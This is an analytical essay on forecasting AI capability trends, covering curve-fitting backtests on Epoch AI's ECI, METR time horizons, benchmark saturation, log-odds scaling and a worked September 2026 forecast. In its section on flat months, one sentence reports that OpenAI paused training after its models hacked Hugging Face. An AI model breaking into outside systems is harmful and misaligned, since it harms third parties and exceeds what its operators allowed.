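In its April 2026 study of whether progress has accelerated, Epoch AI asked which curve best predicts results that it has not yet seen. It used four measures:

- the ECI, with GPT-3.5 added to take the series back to March 2022
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
- an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools

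It prepared each series in the four ways already described and fitted eight curves to each version. The slowest-growing was a single straight line. The next two allowed the pace to change. One gave reasoning models their own line, and the other let the software add one break point if that improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameters. The other five curved upwards: a line with a logarithmic acceleration, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR's horizons were already expressed as logarithms, so a straight line fitted to them means exponential growth in hours, and an exponential curve means far faster growth.

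Epoch AI tested each curve by fitting it to the data up to a starting date (June 2024 for the ECI and January 2024 for METR's horizon) and measuring the errors on later values. It then added one observation and repeated the process. It calculated the RMSE for the next point alone and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and chose the six-month figure in advance as the main one.

Separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models did best on the ECI, METR's horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line did best. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers haven't trained models for such restricted conditions, but also notes that a break would be hard to detect because the series has only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

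Epoch AI tested whether a different curve would fit best after removing one model at a time or, in the daily series, a block of days. On any single measure, several of the upward-bending curves also fit well, so the study provides much stronger evidence that progress has been faster than a single line since 2023 than it does for any exact growth rate. All three measures that sped up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and developers can train on the results.

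These rankings may not hold for forecasts one month ahead, because none of the five tests a forecast at exactly that lead time. The three-month error pools every lead time up to three months, and the time to the next point depends on when the next model comes out. The winning curve also benefits from hindsight, since nobody outside the companies had a reasoning model to fit a second line to in June 2024, when the ECI tests begin. In practice, giving reasoning models their own line shortens the window, because the forecast for the next reasoning model ignores everything before September 2024.

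### Going through a second measure

A forecaster can also extend one measure and convert the result into another. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, compared six ways of predicting a benchmark score. Two methods went straight from the release date, or from the amount of computing used in training, to the score. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it:

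$$z = c\,x + d, \qquad \text{score} = \sigma(e\,z + f)$$

Here *x* is the date or the logarithm of training computation, and *z* is either the model's rating on Chatbot Arena (now Arena) or PC-1, a weighted combination of benchmark scores that captures most of the differences between models. The forecast extrapolates the straight line, and σ is the same logistic function as in the ECI.

For the backtest, the researchers ordered 38 models by release date and divided them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the scores of the frontier models in the second, then used the first two groups to predict the third, and so on. The table gives the average RMSE over six benchmarks, in percentage points.

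| Route to the score | From training computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Adding an intermediate step reduced the error when the forecast started from the date. Each group had so few frontier models that the difference between 8.2 and 9.5 could be due to chance. Pimpale and colleagues used Arena ratings as the intermediate step in their real forecasts because nearly every frontier model has one. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so the backtest is weak evidence of how accurate the year-ahead forecasts that followed would be.

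Those forecasts were made in February 2025 for January 2026. The low forecast assumed the researchers' own simple software around the model, and the high forecast assumed the best setup on public leaderboards.

| Benchmark | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering; human experts score 1) | 0.73 | Not forecast |

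On SWE-bench Verified, the high forecast was about 6 points above the 80.9% that Anthropic announced for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. That is a decent result for a forecast made eleven months ahead, and the error is smaller than the 9.5 points in the backtest, though a developer's own figure is only roughly comparable to a leaderboard result. The low forecasts are harder to score because someone would have to run later models in the researchers' original set-up. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench problems in that set-up and 62.2% in the best public one, a 29-point gap that is larger than a year of progress under the low forecast.

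Pimpale and colleagues warned that their method might be too conservative because it did not account for models that improve by computing for longer before they answer. The high version of their forecast had SWE-bench Verified scores reaching 90% around March 2026, with a wide 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027.

### An S-curve or an exponential?

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that METR's results fit a levelling-off at least as well as exponential growth. They took the 15 record-setting models up to November 2025 and fitted a logistic curve to the horizons in minutes:

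$$h(t) = \frac{\gamma}{1 + e^{-\delta(t - t_0)}}$$

The ceiling is γ, and the turning point *t*₀ is the date when the curve reaches half the ceiling and is growing fastest in minutes per month. The paper estimated *t*₀ as 6 June 2025, and its ICML conference version, *Position*, still puts it in the past. METR's original paper had placed the turning point of such a curve far in the future.

The S-curve's typical error is about 5 minutes, compared with 18 for METR's exponential. But METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, where a 10% miss counts the same for every model. In minutes, a 10% miss is 3 seconds for GPT-3.5 and 17 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, so the last few models largely determine which curve has the smaller error. The S-curve also has three parameters, while the exponential has two, and both errors were measured on the data used for fitting. Ge and colleagues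 acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair, and they consider both their forecast and exponential growth plausible.

Their better argument is that the trend may have two separate causes. New technologies often improve quickly at first and then flatten, and reasoning was a new technology in September 2024. If progress in base models had already slowed and reasoning made up the difference, the apparent exponential is two successive S-curves, and extending it assumes a third breakthrough. Their model therefore multiplies a base component by a reasoning component, each with its own S-curve. The fitted turning points are November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning.

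Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first and flattens after the last turning point. But percentage growth in that simplified product can only fall over time, because each component stops contributing once it levels off, so it can't explain why progress sped up in 2024. The version they fitted to the data can, because its reasoning term applies only to reasoning models.

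Later results make the simple S-curve's June 2025 turning point look very hard to defend. On the same tasks, METR estimated time horizons of 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so a curve that is halfway up in early June must level off at roughly 200 minutes. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5, which came out five days after the last model in the fit, was 289 minutes. The interval around that estimate began at 110 minutes, so that result alone could have been luck. Opus 4.6 then reached 12 hours and Mythos Preview at least 16. METR measured these two on newer tasks, on which GPT-5's horizon was 55% longer than on the older ones, but raising the ceiling by 55% gives only about 5 hours.

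The two-part curve has lasted longer, because its projections stay close to METR's seven-month exponential until about July 2026. Extending GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes at that rate gives a little over 6 hours for July, but models passed that in February, so the seven-month exponential was too low as well. The reasoning component can at most double after its turning point, which puts the two-part curve's ceiling at around 13 hours, well short of a work week. That is evidence against the two-part curve, though the tasks have changed and the figure for Astra is second-hand.

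Some analysts think the doubling time is shrinking, which would make growth faster than exponential. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* refitted METR's January results with a model that also estimates how difficult each task is for AI. It compared exponential growth, two faster curves and a curve with a ceiling, and all four predicted held-out results about equally well. Models would reach a one-month horizon around September 2028 under exponential growth and in November 2027 or January 2028 under the two faster curves, but almost never under the curve with a ceiling.

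In the comments, METR staff pointed out that including results back to 2019 should rule out some of the curves, and guessed that exponential or slightly faster growth would fit best. The refit with those results still did not distinguish between the curves, and a single smooth trend fit poorly around the bend in 2024. A straight line that changes slope once may therefore describe the past better than any steadily accelerating curve, as Epoch AI also found.

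METR's November update, by Kinniment and colleagues, favours continued exponential growth, at least on tasks with a checkable answer. Newsroom America reports that models remain weaker at work that needs judgement; METR's staff, for example, found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful. Naam makes a stronger case for slower progress in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that OpenAI's data on its own research work show the 80% horizon growing much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart imply. This matters a great deal for what AI can do in practice, but OpenAI's data are a different series from METR's, and each should be forecast from its own slope.

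The dispute hardly matters for a one-month forecast. The next table starts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes on 19 November 2025. It uses an S-curve with a ceiling of 200 minutes and two exponential rates that METR had estimated on its old tasks, one for the period since 2019 and one for the period since 2024.

| Curve | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve | 180 minutes | 189 minutes | 199 minutes |
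| Exponential, doubling every 196 days | 192 minutes | 238 minutes | 10.5 hours |
| Exponential, doubling every 109 days | 209 minutes | 307 minutes | 29 hours |

The three forecasts for December differ by 29 minutes. Opus 4.5's 289 minutes then exceeded the highest of them by 80.

### How late a change of slope becomes visible

When the pace changes, the gap between the series and its old trend grows by a constant amount each month. A forecaster can detect the change once the gap is clearly larger than the noise, and how long that takes depends on the kind of noise. If the ECI's pace doubled from 14 to 28 points a year, the gap would grow by 1.17 points a month. With a fixed measurement error of 1.9 points in each score, the gap would exceed two standard deviations after a little more than three months. If the monthly shocks were instead permanent and independent, they would accumulate too,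 and detecting the same doubling would take nearly seven months. If the pace halved, the gap would grow only half as fast, so detection would take twice as long in the first case and four times as long in the second. A slowdown therefore takes longer to detect than a speed-up by the same factor, even when the forecaster knows the old slope exactly.

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly they could detect an acceleration in simulated benchmark scores. They fitted a line with one break to the frontier and counted an acceleration as detected if the slope after the break was at least twice the slope before it. With moderate noise, they detected a doubling of the slope within two to three months. Detection took about four times as long when they raised the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level.

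In simulations without any change of pace, the method still gave a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If a forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the pace has doubled, an alarm would raise that chance only to about 23%, even if the method never missed a real doubling. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method as a prompt for further investigation.

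On real data, their method found a break in April 2024, after which the slope was 1.95 times as steep. That is just below their threshold, so the clearest acceleration on record would not have triggered the alarm. Epoch AI dates the matching change in METR's time horizon to October 2024 and estimates its size at 40%, so both the date and the size of a break are uncertain even in hindsight.

In practice, recognising a change in trend took much longer than in the simulations. A forecast made from the ECI's trend at the start of September 2024 would have been slightly too low over the next year, because every later record came from a reasoning model. In March 2025, eleven months after the April break, Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their co-authors wrote only that the trend might have accelerated in 2024, in the METR paper that introduced the time horizon. A year later, Opus 4.6 doubled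 the horizon of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, within about two months. Lee concluded that this speed-up could be real or a statistical artefact, because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks and left little to measure it against.

The error from noticing a change in pace late depends on where the forecast starts. If the ECI's pace doubled, someone who adds the old slope to the latest value each month would miss by an extra 1.2 points when forecasting one month ahead and 3.5 points when forecasting three months ahead. These errors would not build up, because each forecast starts from the new level. Someone who keeps reading values off the old trend line would fall another 1.2 points behind every month and be 7 points too low after half a year.

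## Telling a plateau from a pause between releases

A slowdown in AI progress is only one possible reason for a metric to stop rising. The leading companies may not have released a new model, the best score may be close to the maximum, or the test may have no tasks hard enough to show that a new model is better.

| Cause | Typical sign | What tends to follow |
|---|---|---|
| No new release | The latest results include no new flagship model | A jump once the next one has a score |
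| Benchmark near its ceiling | New models score close to the maximum and close to each other | Smaller and smaller gains |
| Test cannot measure higher | Values reported as "at least", with very wide intervals | A jump once testers add harder tasks |
| Real slowdown | New flagship models from several companies fail to set records on tests with plenty of room | Slower growth on many measures |

Repeating the latest value can be a sensible forecast for next month in all four cases. But the right forecasts for three months ahead can differ a lot, so a forecaster needs to know the cause.

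### How many flat months are unusual

The ECI frontier reached a new record in 12 of the 23 months up to August 2026, so the chance of a flat month, with no new record, was 11/23, or 48%. If months were independent, the chance of the next two both being flat would be 23%, falling to 11% for the next three and 5% for the next four. A forecaster who uses the common 5% threshold would wait for about four flat months before doubting that records still come at the old rate.

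These probabilities apply to months chosen in advance. Someone who watches the index all year and reacts to any flat spell is much more likely to raise a false alarm. Over twelve independent months, the chance of at least one run of three flat months is 54%, and the chance of a run of four is 26%.

The test is weaker still if releases come in clusters. When rival companies launch models within weeks of each other and then release nothing for a while, one flat month makes another more likely. If the chance of a flat month rose from 48% to 65% after a flat one, three in a row would have a probability of 0.20 and four 0.13, so even four flat months would be unremarkable. The ECI showed the opposite pattern, with only 3 of 10 flat months followed by another. At that rate, three in a row would have a probability of 0.04, but ten cases are too few to tell which rate is right.

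A shared cause can also hold back several companies at once. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some of its training after finding that its models had hacked the company Hugging Face. The heads of both OpenAI and Anthropic have called for slower development. A coordinated pause could keep the frontier flat for many months even if the technology had not reached a limit.

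GPT-4's year at the top of the ECI, with ten flat months before Claude 3 Opus overtook it, is the clearest example of a long flat spell that ended. If each month had a 48% chance of being flat, the probability of ten flat months in a row would be less than one in a thousand. Using the test to reject the assumption that half of all months bring a record would have been correct, since that rate comes from a later period with more competitors. But it would have been a mistake to conclude that progress had ended. In Epoch AI's table, Claude 3 Opus scores only 1.0 point above GPT-4, but o1-mini, released less than seven months after Opus, scores another 10.1 points higher.

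The models behind the leader gave a better indication of whether progress had plateaued or only paused. The best value among models in the same table that anyone could download rose from 111.7 in February 2023 to 118.3 in December. This rise showed that the methods were still spreading and improving, though it did not prove that the frontier would move, because catching up is easier than leading.

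The flat July and August of 2026 were at least partly a pause between releases. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training one unreleased model in July and another in August or September. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that including Anthropic's internal models raised the estimated speed-up in the company's progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times the earlier rate. Outsiders learned this only in November, when the published ECI frontier had reached 174, more than 11 points above the August level given in the September edition.

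### Why scores slow down near the ceiling

A percentage score can't keep rising by the same number of points. The log-odds scale removes this limit by replacing a score *p* with the logarithm of its odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

In log-odds, a score of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 2.2 and 99% becomes 4.6. Going from 90% to 99% is therefore a slightly larger step than going from 50% to 90%. This makes sense if progress is measured by errors removed, because the step from 90% to 99% removes nine tenths of the errors, compared with four fifths for the step from 50% to 90%.

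The scale also follows from the logistic formula behind the ECI. If the score is σ(α[*C* − *D*]), its log-odds are simply α(*C* − *D*), so steady growth in capability *C* produces steady growth in log-odds. If the log-odds rise by *g* a month, the score itself rises by roughly

$$g\,p\,(1-p)$$

The score rises fastest at 50%. At 95% it rises at only 19% of that speed, even though the models are improving just as fast as before.

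The best scores on OTIS Mock AIME, the set of competition mathematics problems in Epoch AI's table, show the effect.

| Date | Best score | Gain per month since previous row | Log-odds gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 7% | | |
| September 2024 | 47% | 7.8 points | 0.48 |
| December 2024 | 73% | 8.2 points | 0.35 |
| April 2025 | 84% | 2.8 points | 0.17 |
| August 2025 | 91% | 1.9 points | 0.18 |

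Progress slowed by about a third between the last two periods in percentage points, but was steady in log-odds. The earlier slowdown, after December 2024, appears on both scales, so the ceiling alone can't explain it. Reasoning models arrived in September 2024 and were especially good at this kind of problem, which probably made the first two gains unusually large.

### Why the middle of the curve defeats a straight line

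A straight line fitted to the slow early part of an S-curve forecasts scores that are too low in the middle, and a line fitted to the middle soon passes 100%. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 went through both stages in half a year. In March 2026, ARC Prize's best score for any frontier model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% on 24 July and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September with ARC Prize's standard harness. Astra scored nearly 100% with a different harness.

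A forecaster at the end of July could have extended a line through the first two scores, which are about four months apart. A line drawn in percentage points rises 7.4 points a month and gives 40% for 3 September, which is 23 points too low. A line drawn in log-odds rises 1.1 a month and gives 66%, which is only 3 points too high.

After Astra's result, the straight line has the opposite fault and rises too fast. The score rose 24 points a month from July to September, and at that rate it would pass 100% around 20 October. The log-odds line through the same two results gives 82% for early October and 93% for early November.

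Two scores from different companies are weak evidence for any curve, and the close match in September was partly luck. Neither method would have helped much before July, because a benchmark on which every model scores under 1% gives almost no information about when scores will start to rise.

Scores on FrontierMath Tier 4 took longer to rise. The best score was about 5% when Epoch AI launched this tier of research-level mathematics problems in July 2025. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, after which Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The average increase was 0.475 a month on the log-odds scale. This rate is approximate because Epoch AI corrected the tier in between, so the two scores come from different sets of problems. At a constant rate of 0.475, the score would rise by 3 percentage points in the first month, 12 in a month around the middle and 1.4 in the last month.

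Log-odds become unreliable at the extremes, and a perfect score has no finite log-odds. A common fix is to add half a problem to both the number solved and the number failed. For 42 of 43 problems this gives ln(42.5/1.5) = 3.3, and for all 43 it gives ln(43.5/0.5) = 4.5. Solving the last problem therefore raises the log-odds by more than two months of average growth, so scores this high don't give a reliable estimate of the pace.

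### Forecasting Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Shares of work, like test scores, can't go below 0% or above 100%. Anthropic says the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. If we treat February as 1%, a straight line through the two figures rises by 4.2 points a month and gives 30% for September. A straight line in log-odds rises by 0.59 a month and gives 39%.

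The monthly values allow a small backtest. For each month, the table shows the forecasts from drawing both lines from February's 1% to the previous month's value and extending them by one month.

| Month (2026) | Straight line | Log-odds line | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | 16% | 25% | 14% |
| July | 17% | 25% | 22% |
| August | 26% | 35% | 26% |
| September | 30% | 39% | Not yet published |

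The straight line has a mean absolute error of 2.2 points, and the log-odds line has 7.5. Most of the difference comes from the starting value. On the log-odds scale, a rise from 1% to 3% is as large as one from 26% to 52%, so the early months largely determine the slope. If the true February value was 0.5%, the log-odds forecast for September rises to 42%, while the straight-line forecast barely changes. A log-odds line through only the May and August values gives 33%. A one-month-ahead forecast between 30% and 33% therefore looks more reasonable than 39%.

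There is still a case for expecting a faster rise. The index rates automation from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), and Claude "leads" at AL4. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above in August, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Since nothing had reached AL5, at least 64% of the work was at AL3, one level below "leads". If many of those tasks are close to AL4, a modest improvement in Claude could move a large share of them there at once.

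Mint reports that Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly, but it seems not to have published a September value by late November, so neither forecast can be scored. Anthropic also warns in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect the numbers to shift if AI companies coordinated to slow down. A flat value could then reflect policy rather than Claude's ability.

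The index is self-reported, and its method could introduce errors that an outsider could not see. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal work records and messages of July 2026 and grouped them into categories. Claude then researched how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. A new Claude version might rate the same work differently. A task list based on July may also describe February's work poorly, which would distort the slope.

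Outside checks are only beginning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on unusually deep access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Readers therefore can't check much of the reasoning behind METR's conclusion that AI is speeding up the company's research.

### Ceilings below 100%

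The log-odds formula assumes that a score can reach 100%. If the real ceiling is lower, growth will slow sooner, but early results can't show where the ceiling is. An S-curve with ceiling *L*, growth rate *k* and midpoint *t*₀ is

$$p(t) = \frac{L}{1+e^{-k(t-t_0)}}$$

Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, and the formula reduces to

$$p(t) \approx L\,e^{-kt_0}\,e^{kt}$$

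The data then determine the growth rate *k* and the product *L*e^(−*kt*₀), but not the ceiling *L* and the midpoint *t*₀ separately. A low ceiling with an early midpoint fits as well as a high ceiling with a late one. The next table shows two curves that both start at 1% and have a *k* of 0.6 a month.

| Month | Ceiling 100% | Ceiling 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 5.8% | 5.5% |
| 6 | 27% | 21% |
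| 12 | 93% | 48% |

After three months, the curves differ by 0.3 points, which is less than the 1-point standard error of a 5% score on 500 questions. No forecaster could tell them apart at that stage, yet by the end of the year they are 45 points apart. The same uncertainty affects the R&D Automation Index. If staff always kept half of the work for themselves, an S-curve with a 50% ceiling through the February and August values would give 34% for September instead of 39%.

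Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because nearly all the available scores lie on the flat early part of the curve. If so, a forecaster who relies on these estimates will tend to expect scores to rise later than they do.

Flawed questions are a common reason that scores level off below 100%. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which uses automatic tests to check models' bug fixes. OpenAI examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that fixed every bug correctly but couldn't know what the faulty tests required might score only about 84%.

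With a ceiling of 84%, Claude Opus 4.5, for which Anthropic announced a score of 80.9%, would have had about 3 points of room to improve instead of 19. But 84% isn't a strict limit, because a correct solution may still pass a faulty test. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, and a model that has memorized the original fix can pass a test that a new and equally good fix would fail. A rising score above 84% could therefore partly reflect memorization. This complicates any forecast for the benchmark, including the survey forecast in the later comparison of published forecasts.

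Some tests also have a floor. Random guessing on questions with four options earns 25%, as Ho and colleagues note. With a known floor *f* and ceiling *L*, a forecaster can use an adjusted log-odds scale:

$$\ln\frac{p-f}{L-p}$$

An audit or the answer format can supply these values. Estimating the ceiling *L* from a few scores is much riskier, because the fit will often put *L* just above the latest score, making any flat month look like a permanent plateau.

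### METR's limit near 16 hours

METR's time horizon has no maximum, but METR can only measure it with the tasks it has. Lee explains that the measurement needs both easy tasks that a model solves and hard tasks that the model fails, because the failures set the upper bound.

As failures became rare, the intervals widened. The upper end was 4.3 times the lower end for Claude Opus 4.5 and 13 times for Opus 4.6. The next record holder, Claude Mythos Preview, had only a lower bound of 16 hours, which METR described as the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*.

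A forecaster should treat "at least 16 hours" as a lower bound when fitting a trend. Entering it as exactly 16 hours makes growth look slower than it may have been, and doing the same for later models would create a false plateau. The second-hand figure for GPT-6 Astra on METR's newer, longer tasks suggests that the models had kept improving. The date when METR introduces new tasks can therefore matter more than the doubling time for forecasting the next published value.

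### Recognising a real slowdown

The best evidence of a slowdown would be several new flagship models failing to beat old records on tests with plenty of room for improvement. One disappointing month is not enough. The two flagship models that missed the ECI record in July 2026 did so by less than the measurement error, and one of them, Claude Opus 5, raised the best ARC-AGI-3 score to 30% that month. Because ARC-AGI-3 had more room for improvement than ECI, that result was a good reason not to call the flat ECI a plateau.

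Progress can also stall in one part of AI development and continue in another. OpenAI uses log-perplexity to measure how well its models predict text after pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. Log-perplexity falls as predictions improve. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and less than 0.8 for recent models. But Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the measure differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. Over the same period, the ECI scores of OpenAI's models rose by about 28 points.

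Zvi attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years to later stages of training and to reasoning models. This fits Ge and colleagues' suggestion that progress in base models had slowed while reasoning made up the difference. Anyone who forecast the ECI from pretraining alone would have wrongly predicted a plateau. OpenAI's figures since GPT-5.3 show pretraining improving again.

OpenAI argues that perplexity will stay informative when ordinary benchmarks saturate. But perplexity scores depend on the test text and on how a model splits text into pieces, so it is difficult to compare models from different companies. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small, and the researcher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement.

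### When to switch to another measure

Benchmarks now saturate quickly. According to Anthropic, models in 2024 reproduced the results of about 20% of the papers in CORE-Bench, a test of repeating published research, and saturated it fifteen months later. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* and classified 29 as highly or very highly saturated. They distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models are statistically indistinguishable but still far from the ceiling. A new kind of model may make a stagnated benchmark useful again.

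Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best scores, *s*₁ and *s*₅, with the standard error of that gap:

$$S = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}\right)^2\right]$$

A value near 1 means that the top five are too close to tell apart. The index does not measure whether they are close to the ceiling, so a forecaster has to check that separately.

The result depends heavily on the formula for the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions in place of the number itself, because a few benchmarks in the study are enormous. On a 500-question test with top scores from 90% down to 87%, their formula gives a saturation index of 0.91 ("very high"), while the usual one gives 0.11 ("low"). When they switched to the usual formula across their dataset, the ranking of benchmarks stayed similar, but only 18% remained in the same category.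 The figure of 29 out of 60 is therefore much less reliable than the ranking.

Akhtar and colleagues also found that older benchmarks tend to be more saturated, though the difference between age groups was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, but only four of the benchmarks were private. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as the number of questions grows. The finding is still useful to forecasters because a small test stops showing monthly progress well before scores reach the ceiling.

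The point at which this happens follows from two formulas. A month's expected gain is about *gp*(1 − *p*), and the standard error of a score on *n* questions is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). The gain is smaller than the standard error once

$$p(1-p) < \frac{1}{n g^2}$$

At FrontierMath Tier 4's average growth of 0.475 logits a month, the expected monthly gain on a 43-problem test shrinks to one standard error of the score when the score reaches 88%. On a 500-problem test, this doesn't happen until 99%, and flawed questions will usually become the main difficulty before then.

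A practical rule is to start recording a harder benchmark when the best score on the old one passes 70% of its likely ceiling, and to switch to the new series when the old score reaches either 90% of that ceiling or the point given by the formula, whichever comes first. With a ceiling of 100% and growth of 0.475 a month, the rise from 70% to 90% takes nearly three months, which leaves time to test several models on both benchmarks. At ARC-AGI-3's recent pace, it would take about six weeks, so recording of the harder benchmark should start earlier when scores are rising that fast.

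Switching to a new series breaks the long trend line, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress* points out. The new series also tends to begin near zero, where its growth rate is hard to estimate and its ceiling is unknown, so the forecaster will need a much wider range for the first few months.

A composite index avoids the need to start a new data series but can hide which skills are changing. Anthropic's and Epoch AI's indexes have differed on recent progress. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that this is because Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while mathematics has more influence on Epoch AI's at the top end. If mathematics benchmarks saturate while coding continues to improve, the two indexes could diverge further. A forecaster interested in one skill may do better with a new benchmark for that skill, despite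 its short history. For the general pace of progress, a composite is safer as long as its publisher keeps adding harder tests.

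## Giving a range and scoring it: a worked forecast for September 2026

On 31 August 2026, Claude Fable 5 held the ECI record with 162.5 points, and the frontier had been flat for two months. A persistence forecast for the end of September is 162.5, and a drift forecast is about 163.6. A decision-maker would also want to know how likely 165 or 168 is, which neither forecast shows. The steps below use the same data to produce a range.

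### Building the range

The forecaster predicts the highest general ECI value on Epoch AI's public page at noon UTC on 30 September. The forecaster has to specify "general" because Epoch AI also publishes indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity on the same scale. The forecast starts from the 1 September edition of the data, which is a day later than a strict forecaster would allow but contains no September releases.

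Persistence (forecasting no change) is hard to beat on absolute error one month ahead, so the starting point for the range is the latest value, 162.48.

**Resampling** adds each of the 23 past monthly changes to 162.48, giving 23 equally likely values for September. Eleven of these equal 162.48 because eleven months were flat. The median is 162.8, the mean 163.6 and the 90th percentile 165.2. This method doesn't assume a normal distribution, which would be a poor fit for a series of flat months and jumps. But it can't produce a rise larger than 6.03 points, the jump from o1, and its estimate of the chance of a rise above 3.2 points is based on that jump alone.

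The frontier can't fall within one edition, so only a rise above 165.2 can take the outcome outside the range of 162.5 to 165.2. This makes it a 90% range. To forecast three months ahead, the forecaster would draw three changes at random, add them up and repeat this thousands of times.

**Known releases.** OpenAI had said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, would reach the company's "critical" capability level. Suppose the forecaster gave Astra a 60% chance of coming out in September, an 80% chance of then having an ECI score in time, and a 90% chance of beating Fable 5. Astra would then have a 43% chance of setting a record. If all other models together have a 35% chance of setting one, the overall chance is 63%, close to the 64% estimated from the age of Fable 5's record. The forecaster then gives "no change" a weight of 37% and divides the other 63%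 equally among the 12 past jumps.

The past jumps already include the measurement error in each new model's score, so adding the published interval for a single model would count that error twice. The range does need an allowance for revisions, because all 23 changes come from one edition and so don't include them. When Fable 5 took the lead in June, the news site ProPakistani reported Epoch AI's scores as 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro. By 1 September they were 162.5 and 161.7. Someone watching the live page would have seen the top score rise by about 1.5 points, even though it was flat in July and August within one edition.

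If revisions build up like a random walk, these changes and the smaller ones between the December and September editions imply a typical revision of 0.4 to 1 point a month. The last row of the table adds normally distributed revisions with a standard deviation of 0.7.

| Stage | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past changes only | 162.5 | 162.8 | 165.2 |
| Chance of a record raised to 63% | 162.5 | 163.3 | 165.6 |
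| Revisions added | 162.0 | 163.5 | 165.8 |

The final forecast has a median of 163.5 and an 80% range of 162.0 to 165.8. The two adjustments together raise the upper limit by 0.6 points. The median moves by a similar amount, mostly because a record is now more likely than not.

The chances for Astra are illustrative, and anyone choosing them after September already knows the outcome. The first row is fairer to score because it follows mechanically from the data.

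### The outcome

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Epoch AI reported an ECI score of 167 for it that month. The score is 4.5 points above Fable 5's 162.5, and only one of the 23 earlier changes was larger. It is also above the upper limit in every row of the table.

Part of the rise may come from re-estimation. Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, by Jaeho Lee, gives Astra 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Sol had 161.1 in the 1 September edition, so its score rose by about a point. If Fable 5's score rose by the same amount, Astra beat it by about 2.6 points, or between 1.6 and 3.6 allowing for rounding. A rise of 2.6 points would fall just inside the original range.

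The forecast was for the published value, so it missed with either score. But the smaller rise is the better measure of whether progress was unusually fast in September, because it compares models within one edition. By that measure, September's progress was good but not extraordinary.

Epoch AI's own 90% interval for 3 September, from 162.0 to 170.8, contains both scores. The institute refitted its trend line to each of 500 resampled versions of the index and averaged the resulting distributions:

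$$P(\text{score} \le x) = \frac{1}{500}\sum_{i=1}^{500} T_i\!\left(\frac{x - (a_i + b_i t)}{s_i}\right)$$

This is the probability that the next record is at most *x* if it comes on date *t*. For each version *i*, the line has intercept *a*, slope *b* and typical scatter *s*, and *T* is the distribution function of Student's *t*. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the average.

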